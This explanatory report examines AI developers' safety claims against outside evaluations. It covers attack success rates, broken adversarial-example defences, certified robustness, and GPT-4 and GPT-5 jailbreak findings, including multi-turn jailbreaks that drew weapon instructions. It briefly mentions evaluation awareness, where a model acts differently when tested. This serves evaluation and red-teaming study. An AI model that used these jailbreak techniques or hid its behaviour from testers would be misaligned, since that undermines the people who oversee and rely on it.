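# Absolute safety claims in AI model documentation and the evaluations that contradicted them

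## What a safety claim says and what would contradict it

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a document describing what the model is for, how the company tested it and what risks remain. These documents contain safety claims, such as that the model refuses requests for dangerous help, resists attempts to trick it, or lacks some dangerous ability. Researchers, government institutes and amateurs outside the company then run their own tests, and their results sometimes contradict a claim, in some cases within days of the release. An apparent contradiction may not be real, because the company and the outside tester may be describing different versions of the model, different safety measures around it, or different harms.

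### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages that developers would publish with each trained model so that users could learn about its weaknesses before relying on it. Commercial face-analysis systems, for example, had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and the errors came to light only once the systems were in use.

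The proposed card has nine sections, a few of which bear directly on safety claims. The developer gives a version number, so that readers can attach a known fault to the right version. The developer also lists uses the model is unsuitable for, and ends with caveats about what the tests left out. One of the paper's two worked examples, a program that scores online comments for toxicity, shows why the version matters. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated such terms much more evenly, so a claim of even treatment would have been false of version 1 but roughly true of version 5.

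Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, at least in the near term, and recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside them.

The documents that now accompany the most capable models are much longer. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that they have become part of the public case for releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the model's own welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on the company's internal use of the model, safeguards, and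 threat modelling (working out who might misuse the model and how).

Developers use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "model card" as an earlier term that companies still often apply to system cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) refers to itself as "this model card" in its introduction. In February 2026 Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, then four days later added a changelog entry about "the Opus 4.5 model card". The two are easier to tell apart by their content. A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer release document that also covers safeguards, risk tests and the decision to deploy.

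Safety documentation is thinner for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields specific to safety. But the safety text was often a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no test procedure or account of when safety breaks down, so an outsider had nothing to check.

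The developer writes the card and does most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house and had outside evaluators test several iterations of the model, some with safety training and some without. OpenAI divides its outside assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe the model on real tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such assessments may help confirm safety claims. The British government's AI Security Institute agrees in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that outsiders can check companies' claims, but considers the science too young to certify any system as safe. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing depends on companies choosing to work with outside evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is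 safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding that work, amid questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

Cards also change after publication, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes a notice to that effect. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three dates by the end of the month, once to correct health-related scores from a misconfigured test. Anthropic corrected figures that named the wrong model two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Some edits change the wording of a promise. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic narrowed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" to match its original commitment. Anyone quoting a card therefore needs to give the date of the text.

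### Safeguards, jailbreaks and attack success rates

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. One example is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Developers add other safeguards around the model, such as monitoring how people use it and running classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that block harmful requests or answers.

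The same model can come with very different safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted users with looser ones. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions with the safeguards removed to measure what a model could do without them.

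Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. Among other things, red teamers look for jailbreaks, which are input techniques that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, though testers disagree about how wide the range must be. Much of the searching is now automated. For example, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

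The usual measure of such testing is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output under a stated scoring rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate depends on at least three choices.

One is how many tries the attacker gets. Many studies count a harmful request as a success if any of several tries works. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time would therefore succeed at least once in about 10% of cases over ten tries and 98% over 392, the number of tries in one published study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. They also ran a test on a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Chu and colleagues had earlier found that plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak,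 succeeded 31% of the time on one try each. With 50 tries per request, Chouldechova and colleagues got 83%. They used different sampling settings and a somewhat different scoring system, so the retries may not explain the whole gap.

The reported rate of harmful answers also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of all attacks. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, it will report a rate of 60% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). If the same judge catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, it will report 46%. The second model then looks a good deal safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

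An evaluation's result also depends on which requests it uses. One widely used set includes ten requests meant to elicit answers that break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them; seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on requests like these is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

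### The parts of a claim

A tester needs to know five parts of a safety claim: the system and its version, the behaviour, the conditions, the strength of the wording, and the evidence. Developers often leave one or more unstated.

It can be hard to tell exactly which system a safety claim covers. Developers test snapshots taken during training, and the model they release may differ. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a reporting checklist item on whether the results came from a version other than the released one. The system also includes its safeguards. For its main jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attacked the model without the product's classifiers and other protections, and explained that the results measure only one layer. Even a careful card can be ambiguous. Anthropic says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" and in another that it "has no safeguards".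 The second phrase probably refers to the setup for capability tests, but an outsider checking a claim about Mythos 5.1 would need to confirm that.

The behaviour in a safety claim is what the model is supposed to do or avoid. "Refuses harmful requests" could cover requests about weapons, fraud and insults, or only those about weapons.

The conditions of a safety claim include the number of tries, the attacker's skill and access, the length of the conversation and any tools the model can use. OpenAI, for instance, reports some of Astra's results by the number of attempts an attacker is allowed, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A less visible condition is evaluation awareness, which means that the model detects it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Axios reported that evaluators then have to work out how such a model would act in ordinary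 use.

The strength of a safety claim depends on whether it is worded as "never", "less often" or "none found". Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a distinction from statistics to separate kinds of claim. "Attackers succeeded in 40% of our tests" is a descriptive claim because it covers only the attempts testers made. "Attackers would succeed about 40% of the time" is an inferential claim because it extends to attempts nobody has made. "This model is safer" is an evaluative claim, which needs a further argument that the percentage measures what people mean by safety. A developer can move from one kind of claim to the next within a paragraph without running any new tests.

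The evidence is whatever the developer offers to support the claim, such as test scores, hours of red teaming or an outside report. Samadi argues that a reader should be able to follow a chain from the version tested, through the measured behaviour and any risk threshold, to the safeguards and the remaining risk. In the eight documents he read, some links were usually not public, including the exact instructions given to the model, how the company set its thresholds, and monitoring data from after release.

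Most safety claims take one of seven formats. The examples in the table are invented.

| Format | Invented example | What would contradict it as worded |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "The model never explains how to make a weapon." | One such explanation |
| Comparative | "This is our safest model yet." | A fair test in which an earlier model does better |
| Rate | "The safeguards stop 98% of the attacks in our test set." | A clearly lower figure on the same test |
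| Search | "Forty testers spent 500 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none." | Proof that they found one, or spent less time looking |
| Threshold | "The model does not reach Level 2 for chemical risk." | Proof that it has the abilities that define Level 2 |
| Cost | "Our testers found no break that cost less than $10,000." | Proof that they had found a cheaper one |
| Mathematically certified | "No change of under 2% in pixel brightness can alter this image's label." | A smaller change that alters the label, which would expose an error in the proof or its assumptions |

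An absolute claim has no stated limit, rate or test conditions, and "robust" or "consistent" can be as absolute as "never". A search claim reports a null result, meaning that a test found no failures. How much this proves depends on the number and kind of attempts made.

Real cards mix the formats. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, which is a threshold claim. It compares the cyber safeguards with those on Fable 5.1 and finds them about equally robust. It also writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." That is close to a search claim, but the summary doesn't give the number of testers or the hours they spent.

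### When a later result contradicts a claim

Suppose a developer announces on 1 March that its testers spent 500 hours attacking Model A, with all classifiers running, and found no universal jailbreak. On 8 March an outside team publishes a universal jailbreak that works on the same model with the same classifiers.

The developer's sentence is still true, because the testers searched for 500 hours and found no universal jailbreak. But many readers will have taken the sentence to mean that none existed, or at least that one would be very hard to find, and the new result contradicts that reading. If the developer had written "Model A cannot be jailbroken", the result would have contradicted the claim as worded.

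The outside team's finding does not contradict the claim if the team tested a different system, harm or setting. For example, the team might have attacked a copy of Model A without classifiers, got the model to write insults when the claim concerned weapons, or tested the model as an agent with web access when the claim concerned ordinary chat. Such a finding may still matter a great deal to users.

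Separating these outcomes requires the developer's exact words, and advertising is a poor source for them. The Lithuanian version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page presents Astra as the best-aligned model in the world, where "aligned" means roughly that it acts as its developers intend. In the system card, OpenAI says only that Astra is better aligned than its own GPT-5.6 Sol. If a rival company's model did better on a fair test of alignment, the result would contradict the launch page but not the system card. Press summaries can also distort a claim, since a reporter may turn "we found none" into "there are none".

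A case of a contradicted claim needs a dated claim in the developer's own words, a dated result from someone else, and a statement of whether the two match in scope. The lag is the time between the two dates. A developer's correction of its own card does not count, so OpenAI's revised health scores are not a case. This report records any mismatch in scope with the result, because it determines which of the outcomes applies. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards. A tester who gets dangerous biological advice from Mythos 5.1 has learned something about the shared weights but has not tested those safeguards.

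## Research defences that failed retesting, and mathematical guarantees that held, 2015 to 2025

Researchers were publishing safety claims about AI systems, and disproving each other's, well before companies began writing system cards. Much of this work concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "car" or "cat". (Unlike the classifiers that companies place around language models, these are not safeguards.) An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

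From 2015 onwards, researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and most of those that others retested failed. A few defences came with a mathematical proof. The proofs covered only a narrow, exactly stated kind of change to the input, but a stronger attack could not overturn them.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation, which trains an image classifier in two rounds. A first network learns from labelled pictures and then gives a probability for every possible label. It might rate a badly written 7 as 60% likely to be a 7 and 40% likely to be a 1. A second network of the same design then learns from those probabilities instead of the plain label "7". Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to be less sensitive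 to small changes in a picture.

The researchers tested distillation on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). They took 100 images from each and tried to make the network give every image each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 900 attempts per network. An attempt succeeded if the network gave the chosen wrong label after changes to at most 112 of the image's input values. Distillation cut the success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST (about four of the 900 attempts) and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

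The paper's summary is worded fairly carefully and presents the fall in the attack's success rate, from 95% to under 0.5%, as a result for one network only. But Papernot and colleagues also concluded that distilled models were "more suitable for deployment in security sensitive settings", where attackers could try other attacks. On 19 July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against a second existing attack.

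That same month Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reported the opposite. They rebuilt the MNIST network from the published description, using the setting that had been hardest to attack, and slightly modified a standard attack. It succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on a network trained without distillation. Carlini and Wagner noted that this comparison wasn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Still, they found no sign that distillation had made the network safer.

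In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner presented three new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They reported that the attacks succeeded on 100% of images, whether or not the network had been trained with defensive distillation.

The lag was about eight months. The 0.45% figure was correct for one attack, and Carlini and Wagner did not dispute it, but they showed that it was little guide to how other attacks would perform. In their measurements, distillation had increased the average size of the network's internal scores from 5.8 to 482. The original attack worked poorly on large scores, so it could no longer find the adversarial examples that still existed. The follow-up paper *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) described the original defence as one that "can now be evaded" and proposed a variant to address its weaknesses.

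### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested defences accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. According to slides from a talk by Athalye and colleagues, the conference had accepted 13 papers on defences that year. Nine offered no mathematical proof and considered a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's design and weights. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the nine completely and one partly. They could not reduce the results claimed for the remaining two.

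The table gives five of the nine. Each figure is the share of images the system still labelled correctly under attack, so higher is better for the defence. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different images and different limits on the attacker.

| Defence | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values, plus training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
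| Transforming the picture before labelling it | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| "Purifying" the picture with a second AI model | 46% | 9% |
| Training on adversarial examples made in several stages | 16% | 15% |

ICLR notified authors of acceptance on 29 January 2018, according to its *6th International Conference on Learning Representations* page. Athalye and colleagues posted their refutation three days later, on 1 February, almost three months before the conference opened in Vancouver. The three days are a little misleading as a measure of how long the claims lasted, because the submission deadline was 27 October 2017, 97 days before the refutation.

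Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the threat model its own authors had chosen, so their results match the original claims in scope. A threat model states what the attacker knows and how far the attacker may alter a picture. They noted that breaking those limits would often have made the attacks easy but would have proved nothing about the claims. For one of the six complete failures, the method's authors told Athalye and colleagues that it was not meant as a defence. They had proposed it as a way to study and detect adversarial examples.

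Both defences that held up relied on adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Neither made the network safe in any ordinary sense. The stronger one labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on unaltered images. The claimed accuracy for the other was only 16%, under a tighter limit on the attacker, and Athalye and colleagues attributed this modest claim to the researchers' use of a strong attack on their own defence. Adding another defence could lower accuracy under attack. The system in the first row of the table combined adversarial training with recoded pixels and scored 30%, well below adversarial training alone.

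### The error the failed defences shared

Attacks on image classifiers usually rely on the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the picture would affect the network's answer. Seven of the nine defences scrambled the gradient, made it random or shrank it to almost nothing. This mostly hid adversarial examples from standard attacks, but the defences' authors took the failure of those attacks as evidence that adversarial examples had become rare.

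The authors could have discovered this by testing against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Many had instead used attacks that predated their defence or were only weakly adapted to it. The random-resizing paper considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

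In their talk, Athalye and colleagues said that the purpose of an evaluation is "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". A failed attack is informative only if it had a good chance of succeeding. They also asked authors to make claims specific enough for others to test. Their example includes an accuracy (90%), a maximum change to the image and the attacker's level of access, so readers know which result would refute it.

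In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. Yet when they retested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, they got past every one. Most added no robustness. The team contacted the defences' authors before publication, and in every case but one, where nobody replied, the authors acknowledged that the attacks worked.

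All thirteen defences failed, but that is not a failure rate for the whole field, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out any they expected to fail for the same reason as one already on the list. They did report on every defence they had picked at the start, so they did not drop any that survived. The effort was also modest. Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the four researchers had spent two months on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues report that they needed only well-known tools.

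Ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, but their authors had often reused one that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Carlini was struck that the defences failed in much the same way as those of 2018, even though their authors had argued at length that they had avoided that flaw.

Carlini partly blamed incentives. A researcher who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, since conferences rarely publish negative results. Each main conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them. Carlini also believed that reviewers favoured sweeping claims, the kind least likely to survive retesting, and rejected good papers that promised protection only under restricted conditions.

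Defences for language models also failed retesting. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads) and broke all twelve. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The attackers had ample computing power, so the result shows that the defences can fail but not how much computing power is needed to break them.

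### Proving a limit instead of searching for failures

In their August 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner described two ways to measure how robust a network is. The first is to attack it, since a successful attack sets an upper limit on its robustness. If changing 5% of the pixels fools the network, it cannot withstand changes of that size. The second is to prove a lower limit, a size below which no change will fool the network. A failed attack establishes neither limit, but the refuted papers had in effect treated failed attacks as lower limits.

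Researchers call a defence with a proved lower limit "certified". Early certification methods did not work on networks large enough for realistic photographs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided this problem with a technique that makes no assumptions about the network's design.

Randomized smoothing starts from any image classifier, called the base classifier. To label a picture, the computer makes many copies and adds random noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every pixel of each copy. The base classifier labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier gives the most common label. A small, carefully chosen change to the original picture has little effect on this vote, because the noise is much larger than the change.

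Cohen and colleagues proved how small the change has to be. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the point on the standard bell curve with 90% of the area to its left, which is about 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The size of a change is its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

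Suppose σ = 0.5, and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64, so the smoothed classifier will still answer "cat" after any change smaller than 0.64. With a vote of 99% to 1%, R would be about 1.16, and with 60% to 40%, about 0.13. More noise also increases R if the vote stays the same, but the vote usually gets closer as the pictures become harder to recognise.

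Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee by finding the worst possible base classifier. When an attacker alters the picture, all the noisy copies shift by the same amount. Among base classifiers that label 90% of the original copies "cat", the worst is the one that loses the most "cat" votes in the shift. Its boundary between "cat" and "dog" is a flat surface at right angles to the direction of the change. After a change of size d, its "cat" share is Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. Any real network that starts at 90% keeps at least this share. With σ = 0.5, a change of 0.3 lowers the worst-case share to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where "cat" stops winning.

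The same imaginary classifier changes its answer just beyond 0.64, so the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the network. Two earlier papers had proved limits for the same technique that were correct but smaller than necessary. Further scrutiny therefore increased the certified distance, whereas it had nearly always reduced the figures reported for uncertified defences.

Athalye and colleagues left the two ICLR papers with provable claims out of their 2018 retest, so the retest is not evidence that certified defences hold. A certificate depends on its proof. An attack that succeeded inside the certified distance would reveal a mistake in the mathematics, the software or the assumptions, or one of the rare statistical errors that the method allows for.

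### What the certificate leaves out and what it costs

A distance of 0.64 is small. An attacker who used it all on one pixel could change that pixel by 163 of 255 brightness levels. The same distance allows changing 1,000 pixels by about five levels each, or every colour value in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by less than half a level. The attackers in the 2018 retest were often allowed larger changes. On CIFAR-10, they could typically change every colour value by 0.031, which adds up to a distance of about 1.7 on those small images, more than a certificate of 0.64 would have covered.

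The certificate also does not cover changes that are large in this sense but harmless to a human eye, such as turning the picture slightly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the usual kind of noise certifies the same distance in every direction, describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, and mentions research into the limits of smoothing.

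A certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label will not change within the certified distance, but the label may still be wrong. Each picture needs its own calculation. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. Even within the certified distance, an attacker may be able to make the vote so close that a practical version of the system declines to answer.

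The main cost is accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their system gave a correct label, certified to a distance of 0.5, for 49% of the test images. Without any attack it labelled 67% correctly. For comparison, the undefended ImageNet network that Athalye and colleagues used, which had a different design, scored 78%. Certifying larger changes needs more noise, and the figures drop further:

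| Certified distance | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certification is also slow. It took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture, while an uncertified answer based on 100 noisy copies of the picture took 0.15 seconds.

Language models are much harder to certify because the theorem requires a fixed list of labels and a measure of distance under which small changes are the ones that matter. Text has no obvious equivalent. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an attacker can completely rewrite a harmful request without changing what it asks for. Researchers have developed certificates for text, and were still working on them in 2025, but these cover only limited edits to a prompt, such as a few changed or added words. They do not come close to proving that no universal jailbreak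 exists, and companies that make claims about universal jailbreaks have relied on hours of searching instead.

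## Launch claims from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, 2023 to early 2026

Companies launching language models have mostly claimed that the new model is safer than the last one, or at least as safe as its rivals. Between 2023 and early 2026, outside testers challenged the safety claims made at four prominent launches: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fastest testers published their results the day after release.

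Several of these results contradict what a customer would probably have understood a developer's claim to mean, but none proves that a claim was false as worded. The evidence is also uneven. Researchers, mostly at universities, tested GPT-4 with thousands of prompts and published their data, while most of the later reports came from security companies that described a few answers.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On its page for the model, OpenAI promised "safer and more useful responses" and wrote that GPT-4 was "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, "on our internal evaluations". The 82% is relative to GPT-3.5's rate, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 still responded to such requests. A fall from 50% to 9% is an 82% cut, and so is a fall from 1% to 0.18%.

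OpenAI repeated the figure in GPT-4's system card, in a sentence that doesn't mention internal evaluations. The law firm Morrison Foerster also left them out when it repeated the figure in its briefing *GPT-4 Release*. The card also reports results on RealToxicityPrompts, a public test that gives a model a large set of unfinished sentences to continue. GPT-4 produced offensive ("toxic") continuations 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

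OpenAI hedged its launch claims about GPT-4. Its page for the model lists "adversarial prompts" among the known limitations, along with social biases and invented facts. According to Fortune (2023), the company told people to take "great care" when using GPT-4, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "still flawed, still limited".

Three months later, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on eight subjects, including toxicity, bias, privacy and fairness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of research on trustworthy language models, places *DecodingTrust* among the first broad evaluations of proprietary models. Most of the 19 *DecodingTrust* researchers worked at universities, but one worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and another had done part of the work there. The team tested the 14 March version of GPT-4,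 which was the model OpenAI had made its claims about.

For the toxicity test, the researchers took 1,200 of the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and 1,200 ordinary ones, and had each model continue every prompt 25 times. An automated scorer rated the continuations, and a prompt counted against the model if any of the 25 was toxic. The researchers ran the test once with neutral instructions and once with adversarial instructions they had written to override the model's safety training.

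| Instructions | Model | Hard prompts with a toxic continuation | Ordinary prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | GPT-3.5 | 32% | 1.2% |
| Neutral | GPT-4 | 31% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Adversarial | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |

With neutral instructions, GPT-4 did a little better than GPT-3.5, and both did far better than the older GPT-3 models, which had no comparable safety training and produced something toxic for every hard prompt. OpenAI's claim of improvement therefore held up in direction. Its size depended heavily on the prompts. OpenAI's own figures make GPT-4 about nine times less toxic than GPT-3.5. In the outside test it was four times better on ordinary prompts and almost level on hard ones. (The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted single continuations and the researchers counted the worst of 25.)

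With adversarial instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both produced toxic text almost every time, but GPT-4's was more toxic. Wang and colleagues scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and averaged the worst score for each prompt. On ordinary prompts with these instructions, GPT-4 reached 0.91 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.76. GPT-4 also agreed with stereotypes more often when told to be biased, and it leaked more private information in some specially built tests. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones.

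GPT-4 was more robust than GPT-3.5 on a standard test that uses text altered to make a model misread it, but it was more vulnerable to misleading instructions. Part of the adversarial text was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it, which an ordinary ChatGPT user could not have changed. The harm was also fairly mild, since the instructions openly asked the model to be rude and it complied.

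These results do not refute the 82% figure, because the researchers did not rerun OpenAI's internal evaluations and much of what they measured had little to do with disallowed requests. They do contradict the natural reading of "safer", that GPT-4 would be safer than GPT-3.5 however people used it. Readers could learn from OpenAI's list of limitations that adversarial prompts were still a problem, but not that GPT-4 could do worse on them than the model it replaced.

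### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and claimed in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that the model "advances the frontier on safety". It based this claim on a new training method called safe completions. Earlier models had learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, whereas GPT-5 learned to give as much help as it safely could, even if that meant answering only in general terms. OpenAI reported that the model was safer and more helpful than before, whether the user's purpose was innocent, unclear or malicious.

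The system card supports a narrower claim. GPT-5 performed about as well as two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, on StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreak tests, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. OpenAI had evidence of progress on plain harmful requests and ambiguous ones, but its card showed no clear progress against jailbreaks, and the launch post did not mention this.

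OpenAI also cited the hours its testers had worked. In the launch post, under the heading of biological risk, it gave 5,000 hours of red teaming with partners that included the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards since May. In the card it gave a total of more than 9,000 hours by over 400 outside testers and experts, in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). That is an average of about 22 hours each. Neither figure is a search claim, because OpenAI gave the hours without saying what the testers found.

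Microsoft, which was adding GPT-5 to its own products, went further and announced that its red team had rated GPT-5's safety profile "one of the strongest" among OpenAI's models. CyberScoop attributed a similar claim to both companies, but the words it quoted were Microsoft's.

SC Media found that at least three security companies reported jailbreaks within a day of GPT-5's release. NeuralTrust got instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages, and Tenable got them after four. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and declared the model, as released, "nearly unusable for enterprise". NeuralTrust and SPLX both published on 8 August, one day after the release, according to SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025).

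SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) is the only one of the three that compares GPT-5 with an older model. SPLX tested each model with no system prompt, with a basic safety instruction, and with a "hardened" prompt, an SPLX product. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| System prompt | Overall, GPT-5 | Overall, GPT-4o | Security, GPT-5 | Security, GPT-4o | Safety, GPT-5 | Safety, GPT-4o |
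|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 29 | 2 | 82 | 14 | 20 |
| Basic | 57 | 81 | 43 | 52 | 57 | 95 |
| Hardened by SPLX | 55 | 97 | 55 | 94 | 52 | 98 |

The scores are hard to interpret, though they look damaging for GPT-5, which is below GPT-4o in every cell. OpenAI's card had reported roughly equal results for the two on a different test. Oddly, adding a basic safety instruction lowered GPT-4o's security score from 82 to 52, and SPLX didn't explain why. The overall score also covers "business alignment", which includes whether the model strays from its assigned task or recommends a competitor's product, and SPLX gave no weights for combining the parts. GPT-5 also consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, and SPLX didn't specify which model answered.

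SPLX sells the hardened prompt and recommended it in the same post as a way to bring GPT-5 up to "enterprise-grade" safety. But in SPLX's table, the hardened prompt lowered GPT-5's safety score from 57 to 52 and its overall score from 57 to 55, although it improved the security and business scores.

Press coverage further obscured what the numbers meant. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* reported that without a system prompt the model "failed 89% of the time", letting an attack succeed. The 89% is 100 minus the overall score of 11, and the article's other failure rates for GPT-5, 43% and 45%, are 100 minus 57 and 100 minus 55. The 89% is not an attack success rate, because praising a rival's product would also have counted as a failure.

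An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that the company was "continually improving safeguards that make our models more robust against exploits like jailbreaks". When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's findings, OpenAI pointed to its StrongReject testing. It did not dispute that the jailbreaks had worked. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's co-founder, guessed that OpenAI and Microsoft had used a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry.

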